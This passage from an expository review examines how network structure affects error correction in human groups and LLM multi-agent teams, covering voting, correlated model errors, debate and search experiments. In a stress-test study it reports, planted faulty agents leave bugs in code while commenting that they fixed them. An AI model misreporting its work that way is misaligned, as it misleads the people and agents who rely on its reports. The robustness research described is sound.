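The same experiments included two remedies. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's role description that allows it to challenge the messages it receives. The reasoning is that agents often have the knowledge to spot a colleague's mistake but stick to their assigned job. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, checks it and corrects it before it goes on. Huang and colleagues tried both on one linear system and one flat one. These are the scores for the linear system, Self-collaboration, on the programming problems:

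| Planted errors | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with a rewritten role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder's messages altered | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The figure of "up to 96.4%" comes from the middle row and is the share of lost performance that the two remedies together recovered. The faulty coder lowered the team's score by 76.2 − 43.3 = 32.9 points, and the remedies restored 75.0 − 43.3 = 31.7 of them, or 96.4%. The team solved 125 of 164 problems without planted errors, 71 with a faulty coder, and 123 with the faulty coder and both remedies. The lay summary by Huang and colleagues correctly describes the figure as a share of lost performance, but the abstract describes it as recovering 96.4% of errors, which suggests that the agents found nearly all the planted mistakes. The figure is also the best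 result for this system; with altered messages the share was 93%.

On its own, the Challenger recovered 83% of the loss from the faulty coder and 88% of the loss from altered messages. It did this without adding an agent, by changing what agents were allowed to do with a message. Much of this chain's apparent weakness must therefore have come from its agents' roles rather than its links. Leavitt suspected something similar of the outer members of his star groups.

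Whether an Inspector can catch errors depends on the task. In a programming task, an inspector can read the problem and judge the code against it. In the marble task, an inspector who read "greenish" could not have known which marble it meant, and so could not have checked or corrected the word without asking the marble's owner.

These experiments also show that LLM agents are uneven checkers. In all six systems, agents accepted buggy code when a faulty agent left the bug in place and added a comment saying it had fixed it. Yet planted errors sometimes raised a team's score. In one Camel run, an obvious planted mistake led the second agent to demand a correction, and the first agent then also repaired an older mistake that neither had mentioned. Longer discussion did not guarantee repair. With planted errors, Camel's agents averaged 8.9 rounds on problems they got right and 11.6 on problems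 they got wrong.

### A second route for the same evidence

A more recent experiment comes closer to testing the difference between the chain and the ring. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a chain in which a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. A second version added a link that took the worker's evidence directly to the final agent. The researchers call this version "flat", though it has little in common with Huang and colleagues' flat systems. In a third version, a supervisor gave the worker its task and received the evidence back. The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages across 100 tasks and three models.

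With these faults, the chain completed 3.3% of its tasks, the supervised version 3.2%, and the chain with the extra link 53.0%. Almost all of the gain came in cases where the fault affected the handoff of evidence to the verifier. When that message was lost, the extra link raised the success rate by 66.5 points. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced any evidence, the networks' success rates differed by less than a point.

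Two features of the design make this gap larger than a working team should expect. First, the extra link carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so the fault could never reach it. In later tests, Zhou and colleagues found that recovery failed when the same fault hit every available path. Second, some tasks counted as successes only if the expected evidence arrived with the answer. One run counted as a failure because the message lacked three required fields, even though the team's answer was correct. The experiment is convincing evidence that a clean second copy is valuable, but weaker evidence that agents can work out which of two conflicting copies is wrong, because a lost message leaves only one copy.

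In one group of tasks, agents queried a website repeatedly, which also gave them a second chance to get missing information. Zhou and colleagues deleted one of the replies in each of 110 runs of the chain and the supervised version. In 82 runs, a later reply contained the needed table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs, in which no later reply contained the table, all failed.

Messages that arrived readable but incomplete were the faults most like the mottled marbles. Of the fully recorded failures caused by incomplete messages, 76% showed no immediate sign of trouble, whereas a message that never reached the verifier always produced one. A receiver can easily notice that a message is missing, but it has no reason to question a well-formed one unless it knows what the message should have contained.

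An agent may accept a wrong message even when it has good evidence of its own. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the evidence for a question and compared its answers with and without a draft from another agent. Of the 2,667 questions that the model answered correctly alone in at least two of three attempts, it switched to a wrong answer on 297 (11.1%) after seeing the draft. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers examined, the model had adopted the same wrong answer that the draft gave.

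Chance variation between attempts explains little of this. In one comparison, 17 correct answers turned wrong after the model read the draft, but only 2 did when it had the same number of attempts without the draft. Letting the model answer before reading the draft didn't protect it, nor did an instruction to prioritize the evidence. The Challenger's instructions had a far more encouraging result, though on different tasks and models. Telling the model exactly where the draft was wrong helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help. Discarding the draft is not a general solution, because it lowered performance by 20.7 to 25.4 points on items where the draft was right.

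A second route lets LLM agents notice an error, as it did for the ring groups, but they respond to the mismatch less dependably than the marble experiments might suggest. The models in this experiment also could not query the agent that wrote the draft.

### Asking what the sender meant

In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested what questions can add. They first sorted the handoff errors in 824 logs of LLM teams into four types. Corrupted intermediate results made up 36.8%, missing details 29.1%, and work sent to an agent without the right skill 6.8%. The remaining 27.3% were what they call referential drift, which is nearly the same as the marble problem. Agents use a name, pronoun or variable without settling what it refers to, and later agents take it to mean different things.

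Their remedy is a separate model that reads each message as one agent passes it to the next. It decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and how to phrase the question. Lin and colleagues trained it first on examples from a stronger model and then by trial and error, with a reward for questions that cleared up the problem and a penalty for asking too often. Across five benchmarks, adding the separate model raised accuracy by up to 4.69% and increased time and cost by less than 10%.

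The gain is modest, and it measures final accuracy across all four types of error, so it could have come mostly from recovering missing details. A closer test of the two-way condition would use facts that only one agent can see and that the agents have no agreed words for, then compare the same network with and without letting agents ask questions. The ring groups also had many trials to settle on names and keep them. An agent that starts each task with an empty history would have to ask again every time, unless the system stores the agreed names where later runs can read them.

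## Averaging many judgments, and what happens when errors are shared

A team can also remove errors without anyone noticing them. If several members answer the same question separately, a vote or an average can be right even when many answers are wrong. This works without discussion or a second route for messages, but only if the members make different mistakes.

### Why five votes can beat one

Suppose five members answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 65% of the time, and one member's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right if at least three members are. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.65<sup>3</sup> × 0.35<sup>2</sup>, or 0.336. The chance is 0.312 for exactly four and 0.116 for all five. These add up to 0.765, so the group is right about 76% of the time. For any odd number of members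 *n*, each right with probability *p*, the formula is:

*P* = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>, added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2

Fifteen such members would be right 89% of the time. But when members are wrong more often than right, voting makes the group less accurate than its members. If each member is right 40% of the time, a vote among five of them is right 32% of the time.

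Now suppose that all five learned the subject from the same faulty textbook and always give the same answer. The majority is then right only as often as any one member, 65% of the time. If the members share an answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right about 71% of the time. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. A unanimous answer from five independent members is right 96% of the time, but one from the five who share a textbook is still right only 65% of the time.

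With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that if voters are even slightly more likely to pick the right answer than the most popular wrong one, a large enough group of independent voters will almost certainly choose it. Their guarantee applies when the number of voters exceeds *K*/Δ<sup>2</sup>, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability. With four options and a lead of 0.2, the guarantee requires more than 100 voters, though they also give a separate result for small teams. If the most popular answer is wrong, adding voters makes the wrong result more certain.

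The same problem affects averages of numerical estimates. If each member's error has variance σ<sup>2</sup> and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of *k* estimates has variance σ<sup>2</sup>[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. With a correlation of 0.25, averaging five estimates is only as accurate as averaging 2.5 independent ones. Fifteen estimates are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and adding more never gives better accuracy than four independent ones.

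### How communication turns separate errors into shared ones

Members who see each other's estimates tend to move towards them, which reduces the group's diversity, meaning the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's average. The squared error of the group's average equals the members' average squared error minus this diversity.

Suppose the true value is 100 and four members estimate 80, 90, 110 and 140. Their average is 105. Subtracting their diversity, 525, from their average squared error, 550, leaves 25, the square of the group's error of 5. After talking, they estimate 100, 103, 107 and 110. Every member is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 105. An outsider could have seen from the first estimates that the group was unsure, but the second set looks like solid agreement on a number above 100.

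Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, observed this pattern in an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. Groups of 12 answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everybody's estimates. The experimenters paid students for accuracy, not for agreeing.

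Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the diversity of a group's estimates without significantly reducing the group's error. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. To measure this, they counted how many estimates could be removed from each end of the sorted list before the rest no longer enclosed the truth, and seeing others' estimates lowered that count by about one. People who saw others' estimates nevertheless became more confident than those who did not.

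The word "undermine" in the title is therefore easy to misread as saying that communication made the average worse. In the experiment, communication made the estimates a worse guide to how far the group might be from the truth, but the group's error fell slightly.

The result also depends on which average is used. When participants estimated Switzerland's population density, which is 184 people per square kilometre, the arithmetic mean of their first estimates was 2,644 because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so limits the effect of such guesses, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error with the geometric mean, but the condition that showed participants an average used the arithmetic mean, which was a poor summary of the group's estimates.

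### Why decentralized groups improved and stars followed the centre

If everyone repeatedly moves towards their neighbours' average, and everyone has equal influence, the group converges on the average it started with. Communication can improve that average only if the more accurate members have more influence.

This happened in an experiment reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017). Groups of 40 people estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. They could then revise their estimates twice, after seeing the average estimate of their network neighbours. Each person had four neighbours in 13 decentralized groups, while another 13 groups were connected in a star network. Eight control groups revised without seeing anyone else's estimates.

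In the decentralized groups, the error of the average fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first estimates, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups it barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. The error fell in the decentralized groups because inaccurate people changed their estimates more than accurate people did, even when both were equally far from their neighbours' average, so the inaccurate people moved towards the accurate ones.

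In a star, the outer members see only the central member's estimate. Suppose four outer members' estimates average 110 and the central member's is 90, so the group's average is 106. If the central member's estimate comes to carry half the weight, the average moves to 100. This eliminates the error if the truth is 100, but increases it from 9 to 15 if the truth is 115.

In the star groups, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central member's estimate lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it lay on the other side. The central member was on the helpful side in 30 of 57 estimates, about what chance would give. Choosing the central member by past accuracy would hardly have helped, because people who were accurate on one kind of question were almost no more likely than others to be accurate on the next. Central members' own average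 error fell from 0.98 to 0.78, because they saw the average of all the others' estimates.

Whether a star network helps on average therefore depends on how the initial estimates are spread. According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2021), the chance that a randomly chosen central member improves the group's average is roughly the share of members whose estimates lie on the same side of that average as the truth. This assumes that the group doesn't overshoot the truth.

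On the Zurich questions, the rule gives different answers for the arithmetic and geometric means. The arithmetic mean was above the truth and the median below it on all six questions, so most people were on the truth's side of the mean, and a random central member would usually have moved it the right way. The geometric mean was below the truth on all six. On five of them the median was lower still, so a random central member would have moved the geometric mean the wrong way at least half the time. The same star network could therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which average the researcher reports. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and also concluded that the network's effect depends on the spread of first estimates.

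The 2021 paper also argues that open discussion behaves like a star network even when everyone can talk to everyone, because persuasive or talkative people gain extra influence.

### Noise for one reader and noise for everyone

In these experiments, messages arrived exactly as written. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when they don't, in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. They put 600 people into groups of four and asked each person to estimate a room's temperature in each of 25 rounds. The temperature was a random number between 50 and 250, with no unit, and stayed the same throughout. The researchers gave each person a thermometer that always showed the correct value, but told them it might be unreliable. From the second round on, members also saw each other's previous estimates.

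The groups differed in how the program passed on those estimates. In one condition, it left them unchanged. In another, it added a random whole number between −5 and 5 separately for each reader, which the researchers call comprehension noise. In the third, it added the number once, before storing the estimate, so all readers saw the same altered value. The researchers call this production noise. If A estimates 150, B, C and D might see 147, 153 and 151 under comprehension noise, but all three might see 146 under production noise.

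Salahshour and colleagues counted a round as agreement on a wrong value if the group's mean estimate was at least 5 units from the truth and the members' estimates were, on average, within 5 units of that mean.

| | No added noise | Separate noise for each reader | Noise before storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Share of rounds in agreement on a wrong value | 16.2% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
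| Groups that agreed on a wrong value at least once | 53% | 49% | 54% |
| Weight members gave to the others' estimates | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between the noise two readers received | none added | 0.004 | 0.64 |

About half the groups in every condition agreed on a wrong value at some point, and they stayed on it longer when the noise came before storage. In both noisy conditions, members gave the others' average a weight of about 0.5, meaning that, other things being equal, a member closed about half the gap to that average. The longer stays were therefore not due to people following one another more closely.

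The results differed because more of the noise cancelled out when it was separate for each reader. With separate noise, a group of four receives 12 independent random numbers per round, one for each pairing of a sender and a reader. When noise is added before storage, the group receives only four, and each reaches three people. Each number has a variance of 10, so the noise in the group's average signal should have a variance of 10/12, or 0.83, with separate noise and 10/4, or 2.5, with noise added before storage. The measured variances were 0.84 and 2.23.

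Shared noise therefore tends to move all four members in the same direction, so they can drift while still agreeing. When the shared noise before storage pointed up or down on average, the group's next estimates tended to follow it. Separate noise had no such effect, although the difference between shared and separate noise fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.083). Groups with separate noise were also more likely than groups without added noise to leave a wrong value once they had agreed on it.

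Most groups also started with a shared error. Before seeing anyone else's estimate, people guessed 14 to 18 units too low on average, perhaps because a reading of 200 seems implausible for a room. A group's shared bias predicted its members' later errors better than their personal biases did. Averaging had removed some of the personal differences but left the shared bias.

The same amount of noise did more harm when everybody received the same copy (21.7% against 10.0%). This result is fairly solid (*p* = 0.016), and it held when the researchers changed the 5-unit limits. The comparison with unaltered messages is much weaker. The gap between 21.7% and 16.2% could easily be chance (*p* = 0.278), so the experiment does not establish that noise before storage is worse than no noise.

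Salahshour and colleagues repeated the task with agents based on two old models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Noise lowered the agents' confidence, as it had with people, but the agents stayed far more accurate than people and did not show the human pattern. GPT-4o-mini's errors were close to zero in most conditions. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse with noise before storage than with separate noise, but only at one of its two randomness settings.

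This is weak evidence that LLM teams resist shared errors. Between 96% and 100% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were within one unit of the thermometer reading, so its agents probably copied the reading and had no shared bias to reinforce. On harder questions, the models that Gong and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers after reading another agent's wrong draft. LLM teams have both kinds of channel. If one agent writes a faulty summary into a shared file, every agent that reads it gets the same error, but if each agent summarizes the original for itself, their errors may differ.

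### How often models make the same mistake

LLM agents benefit from voting only if their errors differ, and different models often make the same errors. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found the overlap systematic enough to sort models into families by their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used large sets of test results to compare pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so 99.9% of the time. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so replacing weak voters with strong ones may raise each voter's accuracy but reduce the benefit of having several voters.

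Shared errors still appear in recent work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the best model is known only after the test, and weaker models can lower a vote's accuracy even if their errors are independent. The 87% figure is better evidence of shared error than the paper's finding that, for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The paper concludes from this finding that the collective "knows" the answer, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

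Copies of one model can answer the same question differently because models choose their words partly at random. Choi and colleagues had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answer questions separately and vote, and their results show how much these differences help. The prediction in the table comes from the majority-vote formula, which assumes that the copies err independently.

| Test | One agent | Prediction for five | Actual vote of five | Two rounds of debate, then a vote |
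|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 95.2% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.1% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 93.1% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8% | 93.2% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 95.3% | 83.0% | 85.7% |

In arithmetic, the vote did better than the formula predicts. The formula requires three right answers, but two are enough if the other three agents all make different mistakes. In medicine, voting gained less than one point of a possible 14, probably because a gap in the model's medical knowledge is there on every attempt, while calculation slips vary from one attempt to the next.

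### Debate compared with a vote

The last column of the table gives the results when the five agents debated before voting. Across all seven tests Choi and colleagues used, voting without debate averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.8% after two rounds of debate in a complete network and 70.5% after five rounds. A single agent averaged 72.1%. With another small model, Llama 3.1-8B, voting without debate averaged 72.4% and the two-round debate averaged 69.3%.

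The arithmetic test has a large effect on these averages. Without it, Qwen's vote and two-round debate score almost the same, at 73.2% and 73.4%, while Llama's vote still leads its debate by about two and a half points. So debate lowered accuracy for Llama, whose agents had made separate errors, but made little difference for Qwen, whose agents already shared errors.

With both models, a centralized version, in which one agent combined the others' answers in each round, did worse than a single agent. It averaged 65.5% and 60.9% after two rounds. These results and those from Qwen's longer debates contradict the paper's claim that debate consistently outperforms a single agent.

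Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of how agents change their minds. In the model, each agent's belief is an urn of balls, and each ball is one unit of support for an answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has read. If the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones, and the agent reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs, it can expect three of them to be right. The expected share of right balls is then 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A particular debate may go well or badly, but on average the agents' belief in the right answer does not change.

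This also suggests why a vote after debate can be less accurate than one before it. If five agents are each right 65% of the time, a vote before debate is right 76% of the time. If they then debate until they all agree, and debate leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged, their unanimous answer is right only 65% of the time.

The urn model leaves out the main argument for debate, which is that agents read reasons as well as answers. An agent that can recognize a bad argument should be easier to talk out of a wrong answer than a right one. But in the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, so they showed little sign of this on these questions. When the researchers prevented any agent with a correct answer from changing it, Qwen's average rose to about 83%. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answers, but it has the same effect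 as the stubbornness of the accurate people in the 40-person groups. Two practical versions, which steered agents towards the previous round's majority, reached about 76%, slightly below the simple vote.

These tests favour voting in one respect, because every agent had the whole question. In Leavitt's puzzle, each member holds only one card, so five separate guesses would provide little information about the answer and the members have to communicate. The models were also small, although a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a similar result on school mathematics, with 94.3% for the vote and 94.0% for the two-round debate. Debate scored higher than voting on the medical questions, 84.2% against 82.4%, when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist.

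### Noise along a chain

Agents can also average their judgments during a task, before errors build up. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, had copies of Qwen2.5-7B update a number, a letter and a level over 12 steps according to fixed rules. In the chain, one agent carried out each step and passed the result to the next agent. In the star, four agents each carried out the same step and a judge decided the result before the next step began. In a third network, four agents read one another's results, revised their own and voted.

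Suppose each agent adds a small random error with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and the rules neither enlarge nor shrink earlier errors. After *t* steps the variance is *t*σ<sup>2</sup>, so the typical error is proportional to σ√*t*. The total error over *T* steps is then proportional to σ*T*<sup>3/2</sup>. If the team averages *k* independent results at every step, σ becomes σ/√*k*, so using four agents per step should halve the total error.

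Over 100 runs, the total error averaged 2,094 in the chain, 1,184 in the star and 1,241 in the voting network. The chain's error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the voting network's, not far from the predicted factor of two. However, the star and the voting network also used more model calls per step, five and eight respectively, compared with one in the chain.

The close match may be partly luck. The chain's error averaged about 175 per step, which is not small, and one of the rules multiplies the number by 1.25, which enlarges earlier errors. The judge could also work out its own answer instead of averaging. Averaging only helps with errors that arise separately. When Parks and Alharthi changed the starting number by 15, all the agents in a step worked from the same wrong number, and the final result shifted by 238 in the chain, 247 in the voting network and 444 in the star.

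Parks and Alharthi also estimated the correlation between the copies' errors, taking it to be the amount needed to reduce the predicted factor of two to the observed 1.77. They give an upper limit of about 0.06, but their formula yields 0.09, or 0.13 when applied to the voting network's 1.69. Even a correlation of 0.13 would preserve most of the benefit of averaging. But that figure is for rule-based arithmetic. Choi and colleagues used the same model on medical questions, and voting among five copies gained almost nothing.

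## Searching for a solution: when fast communication settles on a wrong answer

Votes and averages combine answers that members already have, but a team often has to search for an answer by trying something, seeing how well it works and changing it. Members who can see each other's attempts save effort because everyone can use what one member finds. But they may also all drop their own attempts for the first decent one, and then nobody finds the better answer.

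### How a good answer can hide a better one

Suppose four people are tuning a program with three on/off settings. The effect of each setting depends on the other two.

| Settings switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 40 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 1 and 2 | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 45 |
| 2 and 3 | 70 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 90 |

A starts with only setting 1 on, B with none, C with only setting 2 and D with only setting 3. In each round, everyone looks at the scores of the people they are linked to. Anyone who sees a score higher than their own copies the settings that produced it. Everyone else changes one setting at random and keeps the change if their score goes up.

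In a complete network, B, C and D all see A's score of 60 in the first round and copy A's settings. Changing any single setting then lowers the score to 40, 45 or 50, so the team stays at 60 permanently.

Suppose the same four people are linked in a chain, from A to D. B copies A, and C copies the 40 that B started with. D sees only C's starting score of 30, which is worse than D's own 35, so D keeps experimenting. If D switches on setting 2, D's score rises to 70. C copies that, one of them switches on setting 1 and reaches 90, and the others copy that solution back along the chain to A. This takes some luck, because if D had switched off setting 3 instead, all four would have ended at 60.

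Researchers describe such a problem as a landscape in which each solution is a place and its score is the height there. A solution that no single change can improve is a local peak, and a landscape with many local peaks is rugged. They call trying new solutions "exploration" and using known ones "exploitation", terms from the organization theorist James March.

### The case for slow networks

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated this process with many more agents and settings. They used an NK landscape, in which a solution is a string of *N* zeros and ones. Each digit *i* makes a contribution *c<sub>i</sub>* that depends on its own value and on the values of *K* other digits, and the basic score is the average:

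*score* = (1/*N*) Σ *c<sub>i</sub>*

When *K* is 0, an agent can set each digit separately and the landscape has only one peak. As *K* grows, changing one digit alters the value of others, and the landscape becomes rugged. Much like the four people above, Lazer and Friedman's agents copied their best neighbour if that neighbour was doing better than they were, and otherwise tried changing one digit.

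The complete network did better at first, but the network that linked agents only to their immediate neighbours ended with better solutions. In this literature, an "efficient" network is one with short average distances, so the claim is that efficiency helps in the short run and hurts in the long run when the problem is rugged.

Other ways of slowing down copying have a similar effect. Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, kept the network fixed and made copying imperfect, so that each digit of an agent's old solution had some chance of surviving. In another version, agents switched only if a neighbour's solution was better by a set margin. Both changes improved the team's solutions to complex problems, though the team took longer to reach them. This suggests that a sparse network helps because it preserves different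 solutions for longer, which a designer could also achieve without removing links.

How much the slow network's lead matters depends on what the team needs. In a simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025), agents in a complete network mostly copied each other, and the best solution they found was worse than the best found by the same number of agents working alone. But their average solution was better, because everyone ended up with whatever the group had found. The best solution matters to an engineering team that needs one good design, while the average matters to a sales team that needs all its members to do well.

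### Experiments with people

In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and showed them the scores of their own and their neighbours' guesses. Networks with local cliques did better when the problem rewarded broad exploration, and networks with more long-range links did better when it needed less exploration. *Learning along with others*, a later summary from Goldstone's group, likewise concludes that restricting people's access to others' solutions can help a group find good solutions that are hard to discover. These results support Lazer and Friedman on hard problems.

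*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports the contrary evidence, from 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for oil. Each player could see three others, so the eight networks differed in how far apart people were but not in how many neighbours they had. Efficient networks did better, even though the researchers had designed the map with features expected to favour inefficient ones. People in the efficient networks also explored more, although Lazer and Friedman's account implies they should settle early.

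Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite again. They recruited 180 data scientists to choose which variables to include in a statistical model. One problem was to predict a company's weekly sales from up to 14 variables, which gives 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 possible models. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting solutions, one in a complete network and the other in a ring-like network where each person saw the solutions of four neighbours. To keep the amount of information equal, people in the complete network saw only the top four solutions.

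After the first round, the complete networks' average solution was 69% better than the slower networks'. By round 15, the slower network was ahead in all eight trials on both its best and its average solution. If the network made no difference, the chance of one type winning all eight would be 2 in 256. The slower networks found the best possible model in four trials, and the complete networks never found it. The two types differed only slightly in distance. In a group of ten, the average distance is about 1.7 links in the slower network and 1 in the complete network.

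People in both networks spent the same share of their turns exploring. The slower groups found more because their members experimented in different parts of the landscape, while members of the complete networks mostly tried small changes to the same few models.

This is strong evidence that Lazer and Friedman's mechanism works when people behave as the simulation assumes, but Brackbill and Centola's experiment forced participants to behave that way. Participants could change only one variable at a time. If a change lowered the score, the program returned them to their previous model, so nobody could pass through a worse solution on the way to a better one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would search if they could take larger steps or accept a temporarily lower score.

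### Copying the best answer or the commonest one

How people decide what to copy might explain why the experiments disagree. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents on NK landscapes in ten networks, including the eight from Mason and Watts. In the main comparison, agents looked at three of their contacts. Some considered the highest-scoring solution among the three, and others considered the most common one. Agents adopted that solution only if it scored higher than their own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of their own.

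On rugged landscapes, agents who copied their best contact did better in inefficient networks, while agents who copied the most common solution did better in efficient ones. Copying the best contact spreads a good solution so fast that the group needs a slow network to hold it back. A new solution starts out rare, so agents who copy the most common one adopt it slowly and keep experimenting in the meantime, and they benefit from a network that helps good solutions spread. In all ten networks, these agents also outperformed those who copied the best contact.

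This explanation fits the two large experiments quite well. Brackbill and Centola's participants had a leader board that ranked solutions by score, which encourages people to copy the best. Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three neighbours held it. But Barkoczi and Galesic inferred this strategy from published results. Nobody had assigned participants to copy in one way or the other, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

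Another explanation is clustering, the extent to which a person's neighbours are also linked to each other. In a cluster, people see several neighbours holding the same solution and take it for a consensus. Mason and Watts's inefficient networks were highly clustered. Brackbill and Centola's slower network was less clustered than their complete network, in which all of a person's neighbours are linked to each other. So the less clustered networks did better in both experiments, whether they were fast or slow. The two explanations are compatible, because clustering should most harm people who copy popular solutions.

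Which network works best also depends on what members send each other. Akçakır and colleagues gave each of 16 agents one of 100 skills, which let it see some solutions that others would miss. An agent could copy its best neighbour's solution, or it could "collaborate" by asking its neighbours what improvements they could see to its current solution. A chain did better than a complete network when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. Copying replaces an agent's own line of work, whereas a suggestion adds to its options. The simulated groups could get the benefits of both in a highly connected network by collaborating first and copying later.

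In some teams, members can't copy each other because each works on a different part. Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2022), in *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, simulated such teams on 34 tasks. Each agent saw only a score that also depended on its neighbours' choices. Dense networks slightly hurt agents trying large changes, because they couldn't easily tell whose change had moved the score. Dense networks moderately helped agents making small refinements. This gives some support for sparse links during exploration even when copying is impossible, but the effects were modest.

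### Finding facts and explaining them

In the searches so far, members could see how good a solution was, which a detective can't do. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014) gave groups of 16 people 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Participants searched a database of about 70 to 80 clues, up to once a minute, and could pass clues to their neighbours and look at their neighbours' answers. They earned money for every minute they had a right answer entered, but nobody told them which answers were right.

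The researchers compared four networks over 51 runs. The "caveman" network had four loosely connected cliques of four people. A hierarchy had the same cliques in a centralized arrangement. A third network replaced some links within cliques with shortcuts across the group, and the fourth was a ring.

Clustering helped people gather clues but hurt their search for answers. People in the caveman network did not search more than those in the network with shortcuts, but they less often found clues that someone in the group already had, probably because they knew what their neighbours had found. The clustered networks also produced fewer different theories. People in clustered positions copied their neighbours' answers more, and when they copied, they were more likely to copy a wrong one.

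Overall, the clustered networks still earned more, and the ring did worst in every round but the first. On this task, finding more clues apparently helped more than having more theories about them. The result could reverse for a group that already had the facts and only had to interpret them. Shaw drew a similar distinction between simple and complex tasks, though that work was concerned with overloaded hubs rather than copying.

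### When the decisive clue arrives late

In a later experiment, Shore, Bernstein and Jang controlled when people could find the truth (*The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, 2019). They put 1,620 people into groups of nine and gave them 15 minutes to solve a murder mystery. The clues available in the first five minutes pointed to an innocent suspect. After that, a group that searched well could find enough clues to identify the murderer, but fewer than 10% of people did so in the next five minutes. At ten minutes, everyone received a message that logically ruled out the innocent suspect.

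| Network | Average number right at the end (of 9) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Central group with two-way links to the outer members | 4.4 | 4 |
| Same, with most links running inward | 4.0 | 4 |
| Complete | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three linked cliques of three | 3.2 | 3 |
| No communication | 3.2 | 3 |
| Central group with most links running outward | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The researchers ran 30 groups in each network with communication. For the condition without communication, they formed 90 artificial groups by randomly sampling people in another network who had received no messages.

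The complete network had a median of 1 but an average of 3.5 because its groups tended to end with either hardly anyone right or nearly everyone right. The researchers' statistical model put the cutoff for the worst quarter of runs at 2.4 people right in the star and 0.9 in the complete network. The cutoff for the best quarter was about the same, at 6.5 and 6.6. So the star had fewer very poor results and about as many very good ones. The difference in averages, 4.7 against 3.5, is less certain because it is not significant at the usual 5% level.

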